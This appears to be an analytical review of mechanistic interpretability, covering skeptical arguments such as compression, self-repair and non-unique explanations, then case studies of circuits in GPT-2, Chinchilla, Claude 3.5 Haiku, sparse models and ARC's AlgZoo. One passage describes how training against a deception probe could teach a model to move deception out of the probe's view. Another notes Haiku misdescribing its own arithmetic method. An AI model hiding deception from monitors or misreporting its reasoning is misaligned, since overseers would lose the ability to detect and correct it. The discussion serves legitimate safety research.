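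Christopher Potts (2025) replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He thinks they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on explaining. Eric Ho makes a similar case in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. He argues that biologists must rely on imperfect measurements, while interpretability researchers can read every activation and run as many experiments as their budgets allow. Ho, whose company develops interpretability tools, also points to orderly structure that researchers have already found, such as Goodfire's recovery of a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes.

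These replies are right that researchers have access to a model's internals, but that doesn't guarantee they can understand them. Engineers designed the architecture, but the network learned its computation in training. A deterministic system can also be computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation shorter than running the system can predict what it does. Nobody has shown that large models are irreducible. If they were, researchers might still be able to trace how a model reached an answer, but they could not use a simpler account to predict its behaviour in a new situation. Even then, a model whose exact wording is unpredictable might be predictable in the ways that matter for safety, such as whether it will lie.

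The complexity of large models is a reason to expect that explaining them in detail will be hard, and a fair reason to try high-level methods first, but it does not make detailed explanation impossible. The argument from complexity would look much weaker if circuits found in a large model predicted its behaviour on new kinds of input better than a high-level method that took the same effort. Ho concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can ultimately explain.

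### Compression

An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. That is less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be at least a billion times shorter than the model. If a paragraph captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably build a much smaller model that behaved the same way, but Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that this is possible. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

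The length of an explanation limits how much it can capture. A text of $n$ bits can take at most $2^n$ forms, so a kilobyte can distinguish no more than $2^{8{,}000}$ behaviours, while a terabyte of weights has $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. Many settings compute nearly the same thing, so the size of the file overstates how much there is to explain. Still, a model that has memorised millions of separate facts can't be fully described in a paragraph.

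The requirement that an explanation fit in one paragraph is much easier to dispute. Engineers don't hold the whole design of an airliner in short-term memory, and they divide the work and consult manuals. A thousand one-megabyte books total a gigabyte, a thousandth of a terabyte, so an explanation of a terabyte-sized model could leave out a great deal and still be far too long for one person to remember.

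A simplified explanation of a model may leave out exactly what safety researchers need. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle rare cases that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in those cases. Suppose, for illustration, that an explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 99.9 percent of inputs, and that the model does something dangerous on one input in 100,000. The explanation would be wrong on 100 inputs for every dangerous one, so it could miss every dangerous case.

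One reply is that an explanation only has to answer one question at a time. A short account of why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" doesn't have to cover the model's knowledge of chemistry. It also wouldn't imply that engineers could shrink the model, because short explanations of a million behaviours would still be long in total.

The first commenter on Gao's post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, objected that hidden structure elsewhere in the model could still make such an answer wrong. How serious this problem is depends on the question. Researchers can show that a model has a mechanism for deception with one convincing example, but to show that it has none, they have to account for every part of the model, including parts that become active only on rare inputs. A safety team that wants to clear a model for release needs to show the absence of such a mechanism.

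Deciding what counts as one question can also be hard. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of task variants, covering four tasks and three models. One task was to identify an indirect object, as when a model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The variants differed in details such as the number of people or the grammar. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another, and in all three models some pairs of circuits for this task each failed on the other's variant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a related trade-off in five models. Circuits made of large components recurred across examples of a task but looked much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

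A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked whether researchers might end up with a valid explanation for every small region of the data but none for the whole. These results make that a realistic possibility. Such local explanations would be useful for diagnosing known failures, but much less useful for predicting behaviour on inputs outside the regions studied.

Another response is to drop the requirement that a person understand the whole explanation. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, proposes training specialised AI assistants to understand the model completely, even if people cannot. The billion-to-one ratio would then matter less. But people would have to trust the assistant, because they could not check its understanding directly without understanding the model themselves. The first commenter had ruled out this solution by asking for a human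 who could answer questions without delegating them to another system.

The compression argument is strong against a complete explanation that one person could understand, but weak against partial explanations. The best evidence against it would be a description that is far shorter than a large model's weights and correctly predicts the model's behaviour on rare cases chosen after the description was written. Neel Nanda's doubts are more about time. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in an interview that he no longer sees a path to deep and reliable understanding before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman AI. He could be right even if a complete explanation is possible in principle.

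### Self-repair

Even a partial explanation needs testing, usually by removing part of the model and seeing what changes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that this test can be misleading. They gave a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (the answer is baseball), and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

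For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, because the replacement also deprives later layers of information they might use. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before and partly compensated. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The model had never been trained with dropout, which switches off parts at random and so might have taught it to cope with damage.

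Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in individual attention heads, using several families of models and ordinary text of the kind found in training data. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score. If the score falls by only 0.2 when researchers remove the head's contribution, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

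Some of this has nothing to do with backup parts. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length, a step called layer normalisation. A head that agrees with the rest of the network makes the stream longer. Without that head the model divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

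$S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. If the original score is 15, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the head contributed 0.5, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this step accounts for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda trace another share of self-repair to neurons that normally push the correct answer's score down and do so less after the head is ablated. These neurons vary from prompt to prompt. For one head in a small model, no single neuron ranked among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens studied. The amount of repair also varies a lot, and sometimes the model does better without the head. They warn that ablation can put a model into internal states that no real input would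 produce, so some self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment.

All this makes ablation a poor way to measure exactly how much a part matters. It is less of a problem when searching for circuits, which only requires separating important parts from unimportant ones. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, and most of them still stand out because repair is incomplete. But borderline parts are easier to misclassify, and repair may be complete on some narrow tasks.

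Self-repair is thus a measurement problem, and researchers have made some progress in explaining it. It would matter much less if better interventions made the two measures of importance agree. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation step fixed and avoiding ablations that set activations to zero. The first commenter on Gao's post, however, cited self-repair as one reason for no longer expecting researchers to get fairly robust answers without anything like a proof.

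### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even if researchers solved all these measurement problems, more than one explanation could still pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this a failure of identifiability, a term from statistics for whether data can single out one answer. They studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

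They ran each possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found 45,543 valid readings in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, from an algorithm to its location. XOR can be computed in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". For a given algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that matched its intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always led to the same output. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

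Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Some of these differences may be trivial, because a circuit could count as new if it had one extra neuron with no effect. But two different algorithms that both pass the causal test are a more serious problem.

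XOR networks are very different from language models, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on up to four tasks at once. A large model trained on many more tasks might therefore have fewer competing explanations. The evidence from 2026 is mostly against this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the number of connections that some must produce almost the same output. For example, 40 connections have about 1.1 trillion subsets. If we sorted their outputs into a million narrow ranges, the average range would contain over a million subsets. Small differences within a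 range don't change the model's answer if that answer scores far enough above the alternatives.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested groups of neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each question required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the final one, for example "France" more likely than "Paris". Replacing the activations of randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

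Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. A few neurons were often enough to change the model's preferred answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz calls the pattern exploratory because he chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. If it holds up, explanations may be closer to unique when a model is more confident.

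Whether it matters that more than one explanation fits a model depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different entities but make identical predictions, and physicists don't have to choose between them. Similarly, an engineer who only wants to change a model's answer can use any circuit that works. But if two explanations agreed on every input tested and disagreed about what the model would do in a new situation, a safety team would need to know which one to believe.

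The network performs only one computation on a given input, so non-uniqueness doesn't make that computation unknowable. It does undermine claims to have found *the* circuit for a behaviour when the only evidence is that one circuit passes the usual tests. Stricter criteria would answer the objection if only one explanation met them in large models. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify each omission causally. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough.

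### The case for trying anyway

Gao bases his case for ambitious interpretability on the value of understanding a model. He compares current methods to debugging with print statements, where a programmer adds lines that display a few values, runs the program and guesses at the fault. Each run gives only a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's internal state directly and often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding could similarly help researchers test hypotheses that are hard to tell apart by observing behaviour, such as whether a model is scheming.

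Comparing interpretability to a debugger probably overstates what interpretability can do now. A debugger shows variables that a programmer named and steps that a programmer wrote, while a trained network comes with neither. The comparison is best read as a description of what interpretability would offer if the research succeeds. Researchers could test it by giving two teams the same puzzling model, but only one team detailed circuit tools, and seeing whether that team finds the cause of the model's behavior faster or more often.

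Gao's other reason is that understanding should carry over to very different future systems. This would be less persuasive if explanations of one generation of models helped little with the next.

Potts makes a similar argument against people who think analysis is overrated in an engineering field. He says that epidemiologists need genetics and structural engineers need models of wind. He also disputes the charge that interpretability has led to no improvements. He says that researchers used an early technique for analysing image classifiers to build a better one in 2013, and that the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model. Others cite the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power keep beating designs based on human knowledge.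 Potts answers that analysis can also produce simple methods that scale, as it did when researchers found better ways to represent the order of words.

Several of these examples rely on a broad definition of interpretability, and Potts conceded in August 2025 that he still had no success story for safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part in finding or fixing the problem. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

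The remaining argument for ambition concerns what happens when developers train a model against a partial signal. Suppose they have a probe for deception and add its reading to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\, g(w^\top h + b)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $g(w^\top h + b)$ is the probe's estimate that the model is being deceptive, and $\beta$ is the weight on that estimate. Training can lower the second term either by making the model honest or by moving the information about deception to a direction perpendicular to $w$, where the probe can't detect it. Both changes can lower that term equally, but if deception helps with the task, the second may give a lower total loss.

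Another commenter on Gao's post warned about this pressure toward concealment. Choosing among finished models by their readings should cause less concealment than training on the readings, but it still applies some pressure. The commenter hoped that a detailed explanation might be harder to evade than a single probe, in addition to showing developers the cause of a problem.

The danger of concealment is plausible whether or not anyone can explain a large model completely. It is much less certain that deeper methods would resist concealment better, since a model could also learn to evade a circuit-level check if developers trained against it. The issue has practical importance for Goodfire's *intentional design*, because the company wants to use interpretability to steer training. Results from that kind of work could count against the concealment argument if models trained on an internal signal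 also improved on separate checks not used in training. If only the signal improved, the model would probably have learned to evade it.

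## Reverse-engineered circuits and how much they explain

Since 2022, a handful of detailed studies have tried to find the circuit behind a behaviour and measure how much of the behaviour it explains. These studies are better evidence of how far researchers have got than arguments about what is possible in principle. Most of them report a percentage, but the percentages measure different things, and a percentage can be high even when the explanation has a large gap.

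### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI language model with 117 million weights. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient, not John. It preferred the right name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences.

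The researchers worked backwards from the model's output. At each step they replaced one attention head's contribution along a particular route through the network with its contribution on a sentence about three unrelated people, then measured how far Mary's lead over John shrank. This method, called path patching, led them to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers another group, the name movers, away from John. The name movers then copy the name they attend to, which is usually Mary.

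Some findings were unexpected. Two heads lower the right name's score, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident. When the researchers ablated all the name movers, Mary's lead fell by only 5 percent because backup heads took over the copying, an early observation of self-repair.

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues compared the average lead in the full model, $F(M) = 3.56$, with the lead that remained when they ablated everything outside the circuit, $F(C)$:

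$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

That is 13 percent of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance. But a circuit can score well on this test while missing parts that the model also uses. The researchers therefore added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the full model:

$$|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

If the circuit contains everything that matters, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should make both worse by similar amounts. It did when the researchers removed heads at random or one whole group at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging set, they found a difference of 3.09 between the two, which is 87 percent of the full model's original score of 3.56. Faithfulness alone would also have favoured a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the two heads that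 work against the right answer. That circuit differed from the full model by only 0.1 on the faithfulness test, but it was much easier to show that it was incomplete.

The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting which name appears twice, then repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John handed over the milk, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was only 0.4 percent. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

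They did not explain the MLPs, although the model could not do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer. They also looked briefly at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, where the mechanism seemed more complicated because some of the heads that directly affected the answer attended to neither name.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried similar methods on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and is about 600 times as large as GPT-2 small. They used multiple-choice exam questions, which require a model to know the right answer and then find its letter, and studied only the second step. This ability appears to come with size. The full Chinchilla picked the right letter 68 percent of the time, while a version with 7 billion weights did so 26 percent of the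 time, about the same as guessing.

Because the parts' contributions add up, the researchers could calculate every part's direct effect on the right letter at once. Of the 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, 45 supplied 80 percent of the positive direct effect. When the researchers copied the activations of these 45 parts from one question into another, the model mostly switched to the first question's answer. So the standard tools for locating important parts worked on a model of this size. But the 80 percent is a share of the positive contributions, not of the model's performance. It leaves out parts that work against the right answer and covers only the last stage of the circuit.

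Finding out what the parts represent was harder. Some of them, the "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the information these heads use to find the letter into three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that the three dimensions stood for an item's place in a list, such as "third option". If so, changing the labels shouldn't matter. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to half of the loss. Changing the punctuation or dropping the introduction made little difference. The heads seem to rely partly on an option's position and partly on the familiar letters.

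Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study as months of work on parts that did worse when the format changed. Their description is fair, although the researchers did find the parts and failed only in explaining them. The researchers wrote a short program to summarise what the heads do, and warned that its labels were correct only to a first approximation. They expected the details it left out to matter for unusual inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

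### Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Each of Anthropic's attribution graphs, including the one for the Dallas example, explains a single prompt rather than a whole task, and its parts are features rather than attention heads. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features. They then replace the MLPs with these features to get a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret.

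The replacement is imperfect, so for the prompt they are studying, the researchers add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and they hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model. However, nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the graph doesn't explain why the model attended where it did.

In the best-known result, the model Haiku completed a rhyming couplet by following a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise until it reached the last word. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they injected a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". They found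 features for the final word active in advance in about half of the poems they examined.

In another case, Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, one that estimated the sum and one that computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method taught in school, carrying the one, which would have misled a researcher who relied on that explanation.

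Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, although they find this hard to quantify. The published cases are all successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method succeeds, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, though checking it can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the labour at a few hours per circuit for prompts of only tens of words, while modern models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. These hours don't include training the transcoder, which takes considerable resources but only needs to be done once for many graphs.

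Ameisen and colleagues measured how much the method captures in several ways. The strictest test was to run the replacement model without any corrections. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, to leave out trivial cases. Haiku is probably harder to replace, since its reconstruction error was 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the smaller model.

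Two more lenient measures apply to single graphs. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or the prompt rather than from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error node. One representative graph of the 18-layer model scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. The replacement score is lower because the unexplained share grows with each step. If features explain 80 percent of the input at each of two steps, they explain 64 percent of the two-step path.

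The researchers then prune the graph to a readable size, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers completeness by about 20 percent. Next, they group similar features and draw a simplified diagram. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether these diagrams are sufficient to produce the behaviour, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that activate when the prompt is about maths. So Haiku has no figure comparable to the 87 percent for GPT-2 small.

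Researchers also tested whether the graphs describe the original model's mechanisms. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect they measured when they ablated the first feature. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably accurate one layer later, but the errors grew quickly over further layers.

The method did badly on multiple-choice questions, the task that Lieberum and colleagues had studied. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but did not show how the model identified B as correct. That computation happens in attention, which the method holds fixed. Kamath and colleagues later extended the graphs to attention, with some success. In the graph for another prompt, a request in scrambled capital letters for malware,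 nearly all the nodes on the scrambled part were error nodes.

For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues caution against using the method as a safety audit. They think it could catch some problems by luck but would very likely miss an important one. Finding nothing wrong with a model would be only slight evidence that the model was safe.

### What "loss recovered" leaves out

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by a percentage called loss recovered. This is the share of performance that survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations, with removal of the whole layer as the zero point. Suppose the loss (the average prediction error) is 2.0 for the intact model, 12.0 with the layer removed and 2.5 with the SAE's reconstruction in its place:

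$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}} = \frac{12.0 - 2.5}{12.0 - 2.0} = 0.95$$

An SAE that scores 95 percent can still lose a significant part of the model's ability. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5 percent ($e^{-2.0}$), and at 2.5 this drops to about 8 percent. That increase of 0.5 may equal the whole gap between this model and a much weaker one. In that case the SAE has preserved what the weaker model could do, and the missing 5 percent may contain whatever makes the stronger model better, which could be the part that matters most for safety research.

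The score also depends heavily on how badly the model performs without the layer. Removing a layer often damages a model so much that almost any substitute looks good. If the loss without the layer had been 4.0 instead of 12.0, the same SAE with the same errors would have scored 75 percent. The percentage is still useful for comparing two SAEs at the same place in the same model, but it doesn't measure how much of the model anyone understands. This is largely why the Google DeepMind team stopped treating such scores as a measure of progress.

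### Models built to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models at OpenAI to be easier to interpret, rather than analyzing an ordinary model. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The models were trained on Python code and had a structure similar to GPT-2's.

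The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well by removing as many nodes (single neurons or similarly small parts) as possible. They held each removed node at its average value over the general training data. At the same accuracy, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary, "dense" models that were equally good at predicting code.

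One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether the network closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they also do other things.

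Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with a single bracket, and it did, even with the whole network intact. They could also cause errors by putting a stray opening bracket in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed to close long nested lists correctly. An explanation ought to provide such predictions about unfamiliar input, although the model and the task here are both very simple.

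Interpreting each of these circuits took one researcher about a day. The team did this for only three tasks, which it chose because their circuits looked simple, and the third circuit was harder to interpret fully.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Today's chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered weights waste most of that speed. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap, but they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

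Some researchers propose studying an ordinary model through a sparse one. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a small dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's node for quotation mark type and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a second task. If it worked on larger models, it would answer the complaint that findings about sparse circuits apply only to models that nobody uses.

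Gao has acknowledged that neurons and connections picked at random from a sparse model are much less interpretable than those in the selected circuits. A more encouraging follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

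### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

The string and bracket circuits passed a test called mean ablation, in which researchers hold every part outside the circuit at its average value. Gao prefers a stricter test called causal scrubbing. To pass it, a circuit must still work when researchers give any supposedly irrelevant part any value it takes on real text, and when they swap any two values they claim mean the same thing.

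Suppose a neuron outside the circuit has an activation of +5 on some inputs, −5 on equally many others and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0, so mean ablation sets it to 0 on every input. Causal scrubbing would give it values drawn from real text, including +5 and −5. If the model's answer then changed, the neuron matters, and the circuit worked under mean ablation only because that test had removed the neuron's interference.

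The second demand is that each part of a circuit have the meaning researchers give it. If they say that a neuron signals "this string opened with a double mark", then readings of 0.7 and 2.0 from two such strings should have the same effect. To check something similar, Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to be either on or off. Some circuits still worked, but others, such as the bracket circuit, did not. That circuit has a node with three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, in a simple list and in a nested list. They write that their circuits are "not fully faithful" by the standards of causal scrubbing.

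They defend mean ablation as a reasonable compromise. Unnatural average values should usually hurt a circuit's performance, so the test seems unlikely to overstate it. They also did the opposite, removing the circuit and keeping everything else, and the model performed much worse on the tasks.

Activation patching would have been an easier test for a circuit to pass, but it can miss parts of the circuit. In one task, the model has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them doesn't disturb the part of the circuit that copies the name. The test would miss this part, even though the model can't do the task without it.

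### AlgZoo: a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks the field has put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks that carry out simple tasks, each with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

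The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and keep a running record of $d$ numbers, called the hidden state:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x_t + W_{\text{rec}}\,h_{t-1}), \qquad \text{scores} = W_{\text{out}}\,h_n$$

$x_t$ is the number just read, $h_t$ is the hidden state after reading it, and the $W$s are the learned weights. After reading all $n$ numbers, the network scores each position and picks the one with the highest score. The network has $d + d^2 + nd$ weights.

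With $d = 2$ and $n = 2$ there are only 10 weights, and the mechanism is easy to follow. ARC's analysis allowed it to write down an ideal version by hand. If the two numbers are $a$ and $b$, the final hidden state of this version is

$$h = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a),\; \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)\big)$$

For the list 3, 5 this gives (2, 0). The output weights turn it into scores of 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, which is correct. The network has learned to subtract, though the trained version does so slightly imprecisely and gets about one list in 13,000 wrong.

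ARC counts a plausible description of such a network as an explanation only if it lets someone estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning about the weights. This estimate must be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random lists with the same amount of computation. For a network that is right about 95 percent of the time, testing 10,000 lists typically gives an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. For full understanding, ARC also wants the explanation to need no more bits of information than training used to select the network.

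ARC met the easier standard for the 10-weight network and roughly met it for the 32-weight one, but not for a 432-weight network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. The researchers identified some of that network's parts, including neurons that track the largest number seen so far with one number left out. They used this idea to hand-build a somewhat larger network that is 99 percent accurate. But they couldn't use these findings to estimate the trained network's accuracy well, and they offered the problem as a public challenge.

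Several people took up the challenge. One found a simple formula that closely matches the activity of four of the 16 neurons. Another noticed that knowing which neurons are switched on at each step makes the network easy to analyse, and described two regimes, depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. ARC replied by asking for an accuracy estimate deduced from the weights instead of from observed activity. No person or AI system seems to have published an estimate that meets the challenge.

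*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes progress on a related problem. Its method analyses how a network's weights transform its inputs, and it outperforms random sampling. But the method relies on the networks being wide, and their weights are random, so there is no learned mechanism to discover. AlgZoo's networks are narrow, and all their weights are trained.

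An unsolved network is also a fairer test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because there is no existing explanation for them to recite. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 recites the indirect-object circuit, lists particular attention heads, and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. An AI agent that appears to rediscover a famous circuit may therefore only be remembering it.

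### Simpler circuits, smaller models

These studies differ most in the size of the model and in how hard a test the explanation had to pass.

| Study | Weights in the model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 117 million | Ablate the rest, using averages from similar sentences | 87 percent of performance kept |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 70 billion | Relabel the options with random letters | A third to half of the loss recovered |
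| Lindsey and colleagues | Not public | Change features, then the researchers' own judgement | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts |
| Gao and colleagues | At most tens of millions that are not zero | Ablate the rest, using averages from general training data | Passed; causal scrubbing only partly |
| ARC | 432 | Estimate accuracy as well as random sampling does | Not achieved |

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that the field has made clear progress. The 2022 circuit needed more than two dozen entire attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not try to explain the MLPs. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and it uses a stricter ablation test. The analysis is also faster, taking a day for a sparse circuit compared with months for Chinchilla. Gao admits that the comparison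 is awkward because his team built new models instead of interpreting an existing one, but he thinks researchers will be able to extend the method to existing models. He regards attribution graphs as a parallel effort that gives up some rigour to reach frontier models.

Skeptics see a problem in the fact that rigour has increased only on small or specially built models. On a commercial model, researchers now explain one prompt at a time, succeed on about a quarter of prompts, and have no measure of whether the final diagram is sufficient. Google DeepMind's team says it has been disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own, and sees no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough for frontier use. Skeptics can also point to AlgZoo, where researchers have so far failed to explain a network with 432 weights despite having access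 to all of them.

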